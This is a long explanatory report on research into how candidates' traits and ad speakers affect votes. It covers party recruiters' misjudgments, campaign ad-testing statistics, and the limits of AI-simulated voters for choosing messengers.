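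Researchers can learn little from one respondent's answer to one table. Someone who chose Candidate A may have liked her tax policy and not noticed her age. But the computer gives female and male candidates the same mix of ages, jobs and policies on average, so the researchers can compare how often respondents choose each. If respondents choose 51 percent of the women and 49 percent of the men, the effect of being a woman is 2 percentage points. The researchers can use the same 10,000 judgements to estimate the effect of every other row in the table.

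The method also makes prejudice a little easier to express. A respondent who would hesitate to tell an interviewer that they oppose Black candidates can choose Candidate B and cite his experience as the reason.

The average effect in these experiments reflects both how many voters prefer a trait and how strongly they prefer it, so it can be positive even when most voters prefer the alternative, as Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) showed. Suppose that 30 voters in 100 always choose the woman. The other 70 slightly prefer men but let almost any other difference between the candidates decide, so they choose the woman in 45 percent of the pairs that set a woman against a man. Women would then win 61.5 percent of these choices, but if two candidates differed only in sex, the man would win by 70 votes to 30.

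### Sex, race and class

Schwarz and Coppock (2022) reanalysed 67 candidate-choice experiments from around the world that varied the candidate's sex, and combined the estimates in a meta-analysis. On average, being a woman raised a candidate's support by about 2 percentage points. In the United States, it raised support by about 4 points among Democrats and lowered it by about 1 point among Republicans. Results varied widely between studies, and some found no effect.

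Voters who prefer men are therefore unlikely to be the main reason why women hold fewer offices. The two-point difference also gives a campaign little reason to choose a candidate by sex without knowing who will vote. It was measured in a survey where the candidates were otherwise alike on average, and it is smaller than the gap that a single year's change in the national mood can produce.

Van Oosten, Mügge and van der Pas (2024) pooled 43 experiments from the previous decade on candidates' race and ethnicity. On average, voters judged minority candidates about the same as white ones. Asian candidates in the United States did better than white candidates by less than a point. But voters who shared a candidate's background rated that candidate about 8 points more favourably.

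Carnes and Lupu (2016) asked voters in Britain, the United States and Argentina to choose between invented candidates who had held either blue-collar or white-collar jobs. Voters saw the working-class candidates as equally qualified and more relatable, and were just as likely to vote for them. Carnes and Lupu concluded that voters' preferences don't explain why lawmakers in most democracies are much richer than the people who elect them.

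The 8-point effect of shared background seems to conflict with the finding by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues that sharing a person's race or age does not make a speaker more persuasive. The studies may measure different effects. A voter choosing a representative may reasonably expect someone from the same community to understand its problems and defend its interests in office. A speaker who only delivers an argument will not represent the listener, who can judge the argument directly. An invented speaker in an advertisement is closer to the second case, so a campaign could not assume that matching the speaker to the audience would bring it 8 points.

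### When the ballot reveals little

The averages come mostly from tables that give voters a good deal of information. Voters in many real elections have much less. A Californian may face a long list of local offices and candidates they have never heard of, and in nonpartisan contests the ballot does not list the candidates' parties.

Crowder-Meyer, Gadarian and Trounstine varied how much voters knew about invented candidates. When voters knew least, Black candidates faced the largest penalty compared with white ones, followed by Asian and Latino candidates, while women had a slight advantage over men. These gaps shrank as the researchers gave voters more information. The low-information results differ from the near-zero average that van Oosten and colleagues found.

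*Voting Can Be Hard, Information Helps* (*Urban Affairs Review*, 2019) describes another version of the experiment by the same researchers, in which people saw ballots like California's, which list each candidate's occupation next to the name. The penalties for Asian and Latino candidates disappeared and the penalty for Black candidates fell substantially, even among respondents who scored high on a measure of racial resentment. The job title presumably gave respondents better information than a guess based on a name.

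In partisan races, party labels also reduce voters' reliance on other cues, usually more strongly. Kirkland and Coppock (2018) ran candidate-choice experiments with and without party labels and found that voters gave more weight to a candidate's experience when the label was missing. Republicans looked more to the candidate's career and Democrats to time in politics. Removing the label therefore makes voters rely more on whatever else they can see, which is not necessarily sex or race. If a ballot shows only names and faces, voters can rely only on those.

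The Northern Territory of Australia prints candidates' photographs on its ballot papers, so researchers can use official results to study how voters respond to them. Economists who studied these elections found that more attractive candidates were more likely to win, but that skin colour mattered more than beauty. In districts with many Indigenous voters, candidates with darker skin received more votes. Because this was not an experiment, the pattern may partly reflect closer ties between those candidates and their districts, but it is consistent with the effect of shared background in the surveys.

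### Invented candidates and real ones

Respondents in a survey experiment are asked to read a table of candidate traits, so the experiment tends to measure how people respond to a trait they have noticed. It leaves out much of what happens in an election, where a voter may have seen one candidate's advertisements for months, know the other as a neighbour, and stay at home on election day. A trait that many voters never notice will have a smaller effect on the result than it does in the survey.

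Some Swiss towns used to let citizens vote on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship, and sent each voter a leaflet describing the applicants. To test whether surveys match real votes, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked Swiss survey respondents to judge invented applicants with the same kinds of traits. The version of the survey that showed two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes, with estimates of the traits' effects that were on average within about 2 percentage points.

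This is good evidence that people don't simply make up their survey answers. But voting from the leaflets closely resembled taking the survey, since most voters knew little else about an applicant. The applicants also had no party and did not campaign. An election for Congress is less like the survey, so a survey that predicted the Swiss votes well might still exaggerate the effect of a candidate's sex or race in a congressional race.

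Describing a candidate's ethnicity in words can also produce different results from showing it in a picture. In one American experiment, a national sample of white citizens chose between six pairs of invented candidates. The researchers signalled each candidate's ethnicity by name and added either a written label or a photograph. Labels and photographs led to substantially different choices, in ways that existing theories did not predict. Since almost all candidate-choice experiments use written tables, their averages may not apply to advertisements that show a speaker without mentioning race.

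Even experiments that use faces can pick out features that matter little in practice. Thin eyebrows won votes in Landwehr and Wänke's experiment but made no clear difference in the German election, so a campaign that retouched a candidate's eyebrows based on the experiment alone would probably have gained little.

Some election officials draw lots to decide the order of names on the ballot, which creates a natural experiment. Researchers who studied such races found that being listed first helped all candidates, but it raised a non-white woman's chance of winning a seat by almost nine percentage points and a white man's by just under 2.5. The difference was widest in races with many candidates and in those where voters knew little about the candidates.

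## How parties choose candidates

Voters can choose only between the people on the ballot. Party leaders, donors and activists have usually encouraged those people to run, guided by their own ideas of what voters will accept. Surveys of American party leaders suggest that some of those ideas are wrong, so a party with better predictions might choose quite different people.

### Who does the choosing

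In the United States, primary voters formally pick most nominees, and a party leader cannot simply remove a name from the ballot. But according to *Keeping Workers Off the Ballot* (2016), the vast majority of candidates report that a local political figure first encouraged them to run.

The chair of the county party often recruits candidates. Most chairs are unpaid. They staff tables at county fairs, ride on floats in parades and try to find a candidate for every office on the ballot. In *How parties recruit and limit candidates* (Grossmann, 2023), Michael Miller, a political scientist who has surveyed and interviewed county chairs, describes a typical case in which a chair notices the town's insurance agent and thinks that person would be good on the county board. Some people who win such offices later run for higher ones, so a chair's preferences can affect who is eventually available to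 run for Congress. Once someone has declared, party rules in most places stop the chair from taking sides in the primary.

National committees and large donors have more say in races for Congress. The Intercept (2018) reported on a study of ten years of federal elections, which found that party organisations helped moderate candidates in hopeless races as well as competitive ones. A party gains little from a nominee with wide appeal in a race it is bound to lose, so these organisations probably backed moderates partly because they agreed with them.

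Parties elsewhere often control the choice directly. Under closed-list proportional representation, which Spain uses for its lower house, each party publishes a ranked list of candidates and voters choose between the lists. If a party wins five seats in a district, the first five people on its list take them, so whoever ranks the list largely decides who fills the party's seats. In open-list systems such as Finland's, voters also choose between candidates of the same party. Because a list has many places, a party that worries about how voters will react to one candidate can still include that person, though perhaps too far down to win a seat. The experiments on recruiters described below are all American, and their results may not apply elsewhere, since a party executive with a polling budget may judge voters better than a volunteer in a rural county.

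### What county chairs look for

For *Why Local Party Leaders Don't Support Nominating Centrists* (2021), Broockman, Carnes and colleagues surveyed 1,118 county chairs in 2013. In a candidate-choice experiment, each chair saw one pair of candidates for an open seat and said which they would be more likely to encourage to run and which would be more likely to win the general election. The table shows by how many percentage points each trait raised or lowered the chance that a chair picked a candidate.

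| Trait | Encourage to run | Likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the county party, not new to it | +18 | +15 |
| Woman, not man | +6 | +1 |
| Physically attractive, not assertive | +3 | +3 |
| Blue-collar job, not white-collar | −6 | −19 |
| Independently wealthy, not blessed with free time | −9 | −7 |
| Two young children, not blessed with free time | −11 | −10 |

Only the figures for party activity and for blue-collar candidates' chances of winning remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many traits at once. Chairs also thought blue-collar candidates were 28 points less likely to raise enough money. The gap looks wider because this comparison uses the white-collar jobs that chairs rated most highly. The chairs were probably too pessimistic about whether blue-collar candidates could win votes, because Carnes and Lupu found that voters in three countries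 were just as willing to choose working-class candidates as others.

Attractive candidates had only a three-point advantage with the chairs, which could easily be due to chance. But each chair saw only one pair of candidates, so the survey could also have missed an effect of several points. On the paper version of the survey, the researchers asked chairs to list the qualities they wanted in all their party's candidates. About 5 percent mentioned attractiveness, compared with 41 percent for honesty and 37 percent for intelligence.

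This is a little surprising, because Atkinson and colleagues found that parties tend to run better-looking candidates in winnable seats. One explanation is that the chairs read the words "physically attractive" instead of seeing a face, and the words may have struck them as a shallow reason to back someone. In person, a good-looking recruit may come across as confident or personable, and 35 percent of chairs said they wanted personable candidates. Chairs could then favour good looks without meaning to. It is also possible that chairs have little to do with the pattern, and that polished, successful people decide for themselves which seats are worth contesting.

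### Misjudging what voters want

The survey also varied the candidates' politics, making some more centrist than the typical voter in the chair's party and others more extreme. When chairs chose between the two types, Democrats picked the more extreme candidate 63 percent of the time and Republicans 91 percent. Three-quarters of Republican chairs also thought the more extreme candidate was more likely to win the general election. Democratic chairs leaned slightly toward the centrist on that question, but the difference could be due to chance.

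Broockman and colleagues then asked the chairs to estimate public opinion in their own counties and compared the answers with a large national survey. On average, Republican chairs thought 67 percent of local people wanted looser laws on gun sales, while the survey suggested about 13 percent. Democratic chairs guessed 52 percent, while the survey suggested about 19 percent in their counties. The researchers could not test whether the chairs who misjudged opinion most were the ones who preferred extremists, and some chairs may have been projecting their own views onto their neighbours. The figures date from 2013, but Miller told Grossmann that most county parties have no money for polling and often can't keep an office open, so chairs still make many of these decisions on gut feeling.

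### Race and the expected penalty

Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2019), in *Do local party chairs think women and minority candidates can win?*, asked local party chairs which of two invented candidates, whose names signalled their race, would be more likely to win a primary for the state legislature in their area. Chairs in both parties were about 10 points less likely to expect a win from a Black or Latino candidate than from a white one, according to a summary of the work, *How Local Political Party Leaders Perpetuate the Underrepresentation of Minorities*. This penalty was half the size of the advantage they gave to a candidate who had already held elected office. They rated women's chances slightly above men's. Democratic chairs were less pessimistic about minority candidates in counties with more minority residents, while Republican chairs were about equally pessimistic everywhere.

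The researchers later ran the same experiment with voters, including people with confirmed records of voting in primaries. Miller told Grossmann that voters in both parties were close to neutral about race. The chairs therefore seem to have expected a racial penalty that voters did not impose.

But the chairs may be less wrong than they look in that comparison. Voters usually know very little about the candidates in a state legislative primary, and Crowder-Meyer and colleagues found the largest penalty for Black candidates when voters knew least. Fraga (2020), in *Separating Race and Party in Congressional Elections*, studied more than 8,900 congressional candidates between 2006 and 2018 and concluded that race plays a dominant role in who runs and who wins primaries. Recruiters' expectations could produce part of that pattern, because chairs who expect Black candidates to lose in mostly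 white districts will recruit few of them there.

### Strategic discrimination

The political scientist Regina Bateson uses the term "strategic discrimination" for passing over a candidate because one expects other people to be prejudiced. A recruiter can do this without sharing the prejudice. In her 2020 study, described in CU Boulder's *Kamala Harris and the 'electability' trap* (2024), Democrats tended to see white men as more electable than white women and Black men, and much more electable than Black women, even when they had the same qualifications.

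Real candidates face the same reasoning. According to Social Science Space's *"Strategic Discrimination" puts Diverse Candidates at a Disadvantage* (2020), Democrats told Katie Hill in 2017 that a woman couldn't win in her California district, which she won the next year. In Alabama, a senior party official told Adia Winfrey, a Black woman considering a run for Congress, that there was "no point" continuing. Winfrey's case is harder to judge because there may be no way to know how a discouraged candidate would have done. If a party never nominates Black candidates in mostly white districts, it never gets evidence that they could win there.

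Green, Schaffner and Luks (2022), in *Strategic Discrimination in the 2020 Democratic Primary*, surveyed nearly 3,000 likely Democratic primary voters in June 2019 and found that these voters also saw women and candidates of colour as less electable. So a recruiter who expects such a candidate to struggle in the primary may be right, even if few of those voters personally object to the candidate.

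The evidence about women is mixed. *Keeping Workers Off the Ballot* cites research, by Jennifer Lawless and Richard Fox among others, suggesting that party leaders often underestimate how well women do in elections and so recruit fewer of them. Yet the chairs in both experiments rated women at least as highly as men. This may be partly because the experiments gave each chair two names to compare, whereas in real life chairs first have to think of someone, and they prefer people they know. Miller found that they look for deep local ties and a record of party activity, and are wary of newcomers. *Are Minority and Women Candidates Penalized* cites research showing that local recruitment networks often favour men and white people, but that party elites do support women and minority candidates who enter a primary. If that pattern holds, much of the bias takes effect before anyone compares two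 candidates. Many of the chairs Miller interviewed said they would like to run more Black candidates but asked where they would find them.

### AI tools for recruiting and vetting

The Independent Center hoped its AI tool would, among other things, find people outside a chair's circle. The tool also helped the Center look for promising districts, such as those with low turnout and many younger voters. Brett Loyd, who runs the Center's polling, said in the Campaigns & Elections article *Can AI Help Independents Win?* that the group was looking for centrist candidates, whereas most county chairs in the 2013 survey preferred candidates further from the center. Once candidates were in place, the tool would also advise them through a chat interface that could draft talking points for a particular district.

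The Center's goals shrank over the following months. In late 2025, it told NPR it planned to have about ten candidates by spring and to win at least half the races. By early 2026, its senior adviser Adam Brandon said that two wins would be a success. In July, the Center joined a new group led by the former senator Joe Manchin, and NPR's *Inside Joe Manchin's new quest to elect more Independents to Congress* (2026) described a gathering at a West Virginia resort where eight independent candidates met donors. The Center did not need software to find one of them, Kevin Kiley, because he was a sitting congressman who had left the Republican Party in March.

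Shinners (2026) reported in *6 Independents Lost and a 7th Trails in Alaska* that, the morning after the November election, six independent candidates for Congress had lost and a seventh was trailing. In a later article, *When Democrats Stepped Aside, Independents Outran Them. But Only Slightly*, Shinners found that independents in Republican-leaning states did modestly better than Democrats where no Democrat was running, but still lost. These results are weak evidence about the AI tool because they cover independents in general, whoever recruited them, and because no new independent had won a House seat in the 35 years before the Center began.

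Vetting is simpler for software because it mostly involves reading what someone has already written. American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic opposition research group, used AI to vet about 250 Republican candidates, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, which drew on reporting by The New York Times. A party could screen its own recruits in much the same way. Parties spend money on vetting. *Vetting Officer*, a Reform UK job advertisement, sought someone to run background checks and social media audits on the party's would-be candidates.

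In the United States and Britain, confirmed cases of an organisation using AI to find or rank its own candidates are scarce, and the Independent Center isn't a party. The practice may be more common than is publicly known, since a party has little reason to announce that it used software to reject someone. In a survey by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87 percent of campaign strategists said they used AI daily, though for all kinds of work. The confirmed uses involve biographies, districts and past statements rather than photographs.

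### Would better predictions make recruiting fairer?

If chairs pass over Black candidates because they overestimate voters' prejudice, accurate predictions of how voters would respond should help. A county party that can't afford a poll might be able to afford a model built on existing surveys. Broockman and colleagues suggest that reliable information about public opinion might reduce chairs' support for extremists, and the same reasoning could apply to race. A search of the whole district could also turn up potential candidates the chair has never met.

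Chairs might not believe the predictions, however. Bateson tested several messages on 2,219 Americans who opposed President Trump's re-election, and described the results in Good Authority's *Joe Biden isn't the only electable candidate*. Reassuring people that most Americans were willing to vote for women and Black candidates made no meaningful difference, but telling them that high Black turnout was the key to a Democratic victory made them three times more likely to see a Black candidate as electable. Grossmann made a similar point about newly drawn districts that combine parts of Detroit with its suburbs. Local people who insist that a Black candidate can't win there would probably respond to Miller's results by saying they don't believe the voters.

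Software could also make the bias worse. A model trained on past elections has data only on people who ran, and few Black candidates have run in the mostly white districts where party chairs expected them to lose. Its predictions for Black candidates in those districts would rest on a few unusual cases. A search that starts from LinkedIn profiles will tend to find people with professional careers and miss warehouse workers, who already struggle to attract party recruiters.

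Even a perfectly accurate model could do harm. Suppose it correctly predicts that a Black candidate would lose one point in a certain district because of prejudice. A party chair with only a vague worry about this might have run the candidate anyway. But a party that ranks 100 recruits by predicted vote share will put this candidate behind every equally good white recruit. If it does the same in every district, a small prejudice among a few voters could keep most Black recruits off the ballot.

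Nobody seems to have tested which effect would be larger, but it probably depends on what the prediction replaces. Chairs in the 2019 study saw Black and Latino candidates as less likely to win, while voters who took the same experiment were close to neutral about race. Accurate predictions would therefore probably help Black and Latino recruits on balance, as long as the party did not treat every small difference as decisive. Predictions about looks are riskier. Few chairs say they consider a candidate's appearance, so a tool that scored photographs could turn a vague influence into an explicit test.

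### Candidates and hired speakers

A winning candidate holds office and has to face the voters again, while a hired speaker has no power once the advertisement ends. A party that passes over Black candidates therefore deprives voters of possible representatives, whereas passing over a hired speaker may be unfair but doesn't change who governs.

Candidates are also harder to invent than anonymous messengers, because opponents and local reporters have much more reason to look for a candidate who never turns up than for an unnamed woman in a thirty-second video about petrol prices. During the 2024 British election, social media users claimed that Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate in south London, might not exist. His picture on a leaflet looked AI-generated to some of them, and a TikTok video with more than 200,000 views said that he had not appeared at any of the local debates. Full Fact,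 a fact-checking organisation, established that he was real.

Campaigns can also replace speakers more easily than parties can replace candidates. A party that nominates the wrong person is usually stuck with them until election day and has only one result to learn from. With variant testing, a campaign can compare several speakers and drop the weakest within days.

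## Campaigns' own tests: how much the choice of messenger is worth

### How a campaign tests an ad

American campaigns now run many of these comparisons as randomised experiments inside online surveys. A campaign uploads several finished videos to a testing company and says which voters it wants to reach, such as adults in one state. The company recruits respondents and randomly assigns each of them to watch one of the videos or a placebo unrelated to the election, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Everyone then answers the same questions, including how likely they are to vote for the candidate. An ad's persuasive effect is the difference between its viewers' answers and those of the placebo group.

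A focus group cannot measure how much the choice of messenger affects votes. All ten participants may prefer an ad with a nurse to one with a senator, but they have all seen both ads, so the campaign can't tell how they would have voted without seeing either.

Swayable, one of several companies that sell such tests, worked in six of the 30 House races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups in 2018, and in 20 of 36 in 2022. Campaigns rarely publish the results, and those that do may publish only the flattering ones, but Swayable's contracts allowed it to share its data with academics. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every test Swayable ran of candidate videos during the 2018 and 2020 elections. They covered 146 experiments on 617 ads, made by 51 campaigns and shown to over 500,000 respondents. All the ads supported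 Democrats or attacked Republicans. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and the other four did the analysis.

### Small effects, and smaller differences

The table shows how far the average ad moved respondents' stated likelihood of voting for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects. Even identical ads would get different test results, because each would be shown to different people. The researchers knew how much variation to expect from chance with samples of that size, so they could estimate how much came from real differences between ads.

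| Elections | Average effect (points) | Spread between ads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, no presidential race | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the presidential race, about two-thirds of the ads probably had true effects between 0.5 and 1.2 points. These differences are tiny in absolute terms, but the standard deviation is typically about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation better than average wins about 50 percent more votes for the same airtime.

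The 2018 averages are less certain than the others. Respondents could skip questions that year, and those who had watched the placebo skipped more often, perhaps because they had never heard of the candidates. This affects comparisons between ads and the placebo more than comparisons among ads, which a campaign needs when it chooses a speaker. The 0.5-point spread for the smaller races of 2020 is also uncertain, with plausible values from zero to almost a full point.

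All of these effects are also much larger than an ad would have on television. Respondents watch the whole video and answer questions straight afterwards, while a television viewer may be distracted and won't vote for weeks. The study's *Online Appendix* puts the ratio at very roughly 100 to one. It uses an earlier estimate that television ads in Senate races win votes at about $200 each, and assumes that showing an ad once to someone who will vote costs six cents. One showing then moves the vote by about 0.015 points, against 1.5 points in the comparable surveys. Other estimates for presidential races give a ratio closer to 60. Tests outside surveys also find small effects. In a randomised field experiment with ads that gathered more than 1.1 million views, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found little change in the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct.

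Hewitt and colleagues assume that the effects of all ads shrink by the same proportion between the survey and television, so an ad that is 50 percent better in the survey is also 50 percent better on television. They know of no direct test of this, because it would require measuring many ads separately in the field. The effect of an ad that wins in the survey might also fade faster than those of its rivals. But the rankings seem fairly stable. When the researchers reanalysed experiments that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

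On that assumption, testing is a cost-effective way to gain votes. In one of the researchers' examples, a Senate campaign makes six ads instead of one and tests them on 20,000 people. This costs an extra $125,000 and gains about 1,500 votes, or $83 a vote. The gains grow faster than the budget, because richer campaigns can afford better tests and can show the winning ad to more people. In the simulations, a campaign with $1 million for testing and airtime gained about 1,600 votes from testing, and one with $5 million gained about 15,200.

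### Politicians, ordinary people and other speakers

Student research assistants watched the ads in the archive and recorded who delivered each message, along with its tone, issues and use of facts. The table, from the *Online Appendix*, shows how much better or worse ads with each kind of speaker did than ads without that kind. The figures are points of vote likelihood, with standard errors in brackets. The true difference probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

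| Elections | Politician | Ordinary person | Woman | Health worker | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −0.3 (1.4) | not recorded | +1.1 (0.6) | not recorded | not recorded |
| 2020, below the presidency | +0.7 (0.5) | −0.1 (0.3) | −0.3 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.5) | +1.7 (0.6) |
| 2020, presidential | −0.1 (0.2) | +0.1 (0.1) | +0.2 (0.1) | +0.5 (0.4) | +0.2 (0.2) |
| Combined | 0.0 (0.2) | +0.1 (0.1) | +0.2 (0.1) | +0.3 (0.3) | +0.3 (0.2) |

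In the archive, ads with a politician did exactly as well as the others on average, and ads with ordinary people did a tenth of a point better, which could easily be luck. Campaigns often use ordinary people because they expect voters to trust someone like themselves more than a politician, but these results give that idea little support.

Every ad in the archive favoured the Democrats, so a Republican speaker was arguing against their own party's candidate, which voters may find more convincing than the same argument from a Democrat. In the smaller races of 2020, ads with a Republican speaker did 1.7 points better than the rest, which is more than the whole effect of an average ad. In that year's presidential race, the advantage was only 0.2 points, so a strategist who learned from congressional ads that disaffected Republicans were the best speakers would have gained little by using them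 against Donald Trump a few weeks later. With so many features to compare, a few were also bound to look strong by chance.

The best speaker can also depend on what the campaign measures. In 2018, ads with a politician improved the candidate's favourability rating by 2.1 points more than other ads did, but made no measurable difference to vote likelihood. The vote estimate is very imprecise, so the two results may not conflict. Still, a campaign would have had reason to conclude that politicians were its best speakers only if it went by favourability rather than votes.

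The researchers examined roughly 30 features of the ads, some of which concerned the speaker. Only one feature, how "pushy" an ad was, had a significant effect in the same direction in every set of elections where it was recorded, and that effect was only on favourability. Together, the main features explained at most about a third of the variation between ads' effects on the vote, and in some elections none of it.

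Speakers may still make a difference. Campaigns chose their speakers for a reason, and an ad about hospital closures is more likely to feature a nurse than an ad about taxes is. If the hospital ad does well, the cause may be the nurse or the subject. To separate the two, a researcher has to keep the script and change only the speaker. Hovland and Weiss did this with the names under their articles, and the pandemic experiment on health messages also compared speakers directly, but neither study measured votes.

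### Does the best speaker depend on the audience?

Hewitt and colleagues found no dependable rule for matching messengers to audiences, such as using women to persuade women, though many campaigns assume that each audience has its own best messenger. They analyzed men, women, Democrats, Republicans and independents separately. Ads moved men and women about equally, and independents somewhat more than partisans. Within each group, the features that predicted a good ad were as inconsistent from one election to the next as they were overall. This fits what Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found in studies of conversations.

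In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested whether some presidential campaign ads worked better on some audiences. In each of 29 weeks between March 2016 and election day, they showed ads from the race to a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, with a car insurance commercial as the placebo. They ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.7 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero even with that many participants.

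The researchers found little sign that any kind of ad worked much better than another. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and the same ad had roughly the same effect whenever they tested it. Ads from outside groups did no better than ads from the candidates themselves. The researchers call this a comparison of "senders", but it compares who paid for the ads, not who appeared in them. Democrats did respond more to ads that favoured their own side, while Republicans responded about equally to ads for either side.

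This study found hardly any difference between ads, while the archive found differences large enough to be worth thousands of votes. Most of the disagreement comes from sample size. This study split 1,000 people into four groups, so about 250 saw each version. A simple comparison of how two groups of 250 would vote has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Adjusting for party and other traits reduces that error, but the study still could not reliably detect a real difference of half a point between two ads. Hewitt and colleagues had about 15 times as many respondents, enough to estimate the overall spread between ads, though usually not enough to measure any one ad precisely.

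The studies' most important shared finding for choosing a messenger is that some ads are somewhat better than others, but nobody has a general rule for spotting them in advance. Hewitt and colleagues think this is because voters judge each ad against everything else they have recently seen and heard. For example, an ad about a candidate's experience may work differently if the opponent has just attacked that experience. The same may be true of speakers. A nurse may have held people's attention in April 2020 but seemed like a cliché by October, after many other ads had used one.

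Other fields show a similar pattern. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study by Milkman and colleagues (2022) of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination. All of them raised vaccination rates, by 1 to 3 percentage points, and it was hard to predict which would help most.

### Picking the best of ten, or of a hundred

If no rule identifies the best speaker, a campaign has to test several. AI seems most useful here, because a campaign that once filmed three speakers could now generate a hundred. The gain would depend on how many speakers the campaign tests, how much they differ in persuasiveness and how accurate the tests are.

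Suppose a campaign tests *k* messengers and uses the one with the highest score. The messengers' true effects have a spread of *s* points, and each test has a typical error of *e* points because it reaches a limited number of people. Both the effects and the errors follow a bell curve.

The scores vary more than the true effects, because they include luck. Their spread is √(*s*² + *e*²). The highest of *k* scores will typically lie some multiple of that spread above the average. Statisticians call this multiple the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws, and it is 1.54 for ten messengers and 2.51 for 100. But a messenger with the top score has usually been lucky as well as good. On average, only a share of its lead, *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²), is real. Multiplying the lead by the share gives the expected gain over an average messenger:

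gain = *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²) × expected maximum of *k* draws

Suppose the messengers' true effects have a spread of 0.5 points, about the figure in the archive for the smaller races of 2020, and the test error is also 0.5 points. With ten messengers, the winner will typically score about 1.09 points above average. Half of that lead is luck, so the real gain is about 0.54 points.

Suppose the campaign generates 100 messengers but can still afford only the same total number of respondents. Each messenger gets a tenth as many, so the error rises by a factor of √10, from 0.5 to 1.58 points. The winner will score about 4.2 points above average, but only 9 percent of that lead is real. The true gain is about 0.38 points, less than the campaign would have got from testing ten messengers.

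| Expected gain over an average messenger (points) | Same total number of respondents | Ten times as many respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 messengers | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100 messengers | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The extra messengers are worth having only if the campaign also pays for more respondents, and even then the gain grows slowly, because the best of 100 messengers is not much better than the best of ten. With ten times as many respondents, going from ten messengers to 100 adds only 0.16 points.

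Getting the error down to 0.5 points takes about 10,000 people per messenger if respondents simply say whether they would vote for a candidate and are evenly divided. Hewitt and colleagues put the price at about $2.50 a person, so testing ten messengers this way would cost about $250,000. Adjusting for respondents' party and earlier opinions makes the test more precise and could cut the cost considerably. But the average ad in the archive had only about 350 to 700 respondents, depending on the election, so its error was probably larger than 0.5 points.

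The Senate example shows which costs AI can reduce. Of the $125,000 the campaign spent, $75,000 went on making five extra ads at $15,000 each, and $50,000 on respondents. Generated video might save most of the $75,000, but it would not reduce the $50,000, so respondents would soon be the main expense for a campaign that used AI to make many more ads.

The calculation also likely overstates the value of choosing a messenger, because the 0.5-point spread is between whole ads, which differ in script, subject, music and editing too. If messengers alone had a spread of 0.25 points, the gain from testing ten would fall from 0.54 points to 0.17. And 100 versions of one generated woman, with different hair or a different car behind her, would probably differ from each other much less than a nurse, a farmer and a retired general.

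These effects were also measured in surveys. If showing an ad once on television has about a hundredth of the survey effect, a gain of 0.54 points shrinks to about 0.005 points, or around 54 extra supporters for every million voters who see the ad once. Over a long campaign that shows each voter the ad many times, this could matter in a very close race, but in most races it would not.

### Simulated voters as a cheaper test

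Campaigns with more messengers than they can afford to test on people have a reason to try simulated voters, which cost almost nothing to ask. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers know about how these simulations fail, without measuring their accuracy itself, and proposes rules for when a party may rely on them. Claudio Novelli told Karpas in an interview about the paper that his team soon saw the answer would not be a simple yes or no.

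Novelli and colleagues argue that the usefulness of simulated voters depends on what the party wants to learn. A party that wants to know how people form their views on an issue by talking to each other always needs real people, they argue, however good the simulation. When a party wants to compare a fixed set of options, such as several slogans, simulated voters can help, mainly by letting it discard weak options before it pays for a test on humans. Choosing among a list of possible messengers is a comparison of this second kind.

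How far the party should trust the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters. A model that has only been told to act as a 45-year-old swing voter may be good enough for brainstorming. Decisions about paid ads and targeting are in the riskiest category. For these, Novelli and colleagues say simulations can suggest what to test next, but a party needs evidence from real people before it runs anything. This would apply to choosing a speaker for a television ad.

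Some of the failures they describe matter for choosing messengers. Language models tend to be agreeable, so a simulated group can reach a consensus that real voters never would. The models also drift back toward an average person, even when told to play someone unusual, and unpopular or minority views tend to disappear. In one study they cite, models playing opposing sides in a political debate still followed their own default norms and did not behave like real partisans. A simulated audience like this might rate a bland, pleasant speaker highly and miss that one part of the electorate finds that speaker irritating.

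In a test reported by FlowingData, data journalist G. Elliott Morris and the polling company Verasight compared the answers of voters simulated by language models with a real poll. The models were wrong by between 4 and 23 points on approval of President Trump and on which party people would vote for in Congress. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", while about 3 percent of real people did. The average error was about 8 points within the main demographic groups and larger in small groups. According to Futurism, one model, 4o-mini, overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points.

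4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But its errors would worry any campaign that wanted to choose different speakers for different groups. They were largest for small groups, for which a campaign would also find it hardest to recruit enough real respondents.

Poll errors are not quite the right measure, however. A campaign choosing between speakers needs to know which one would persuade more people, not how many people approve of Trump. If a simulation overstates support for every speaker by 10 points, their ranking is unaffected. A simulation could also match a poll perfectly and be useless for ranking speakers, because it reproduces how groups vote but not what changes their minds.

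The gain in the best-of-*k* formula can also be written as the spread between messengers, times the expected maximum, times the correlation between the test scores and the true effects. The correlation is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. In the example above, it is 0.71 when the campaign tests ten messengers on real people, and 0.30 when it spreads the same people over 100. Simulated voters whose scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects would therefore do as well at picking from 100 messengers as those respondents, at almost no cost.

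Simulated voters would be more useful as a first filter. If the campaign used them to cut 100 messengers to ten, then tested those ten on real people as before, a rough calculation puts the expected gain at about 0.77 points, up from 0.54. That is a bigger improvement than it would get from testing its original ten messengers on ten times as many respondents. If the correlation were zero, the filter would add nothing. If the simulation misrepresented what voters like, the correlation could be negative, and the filter would remove the best speakers.

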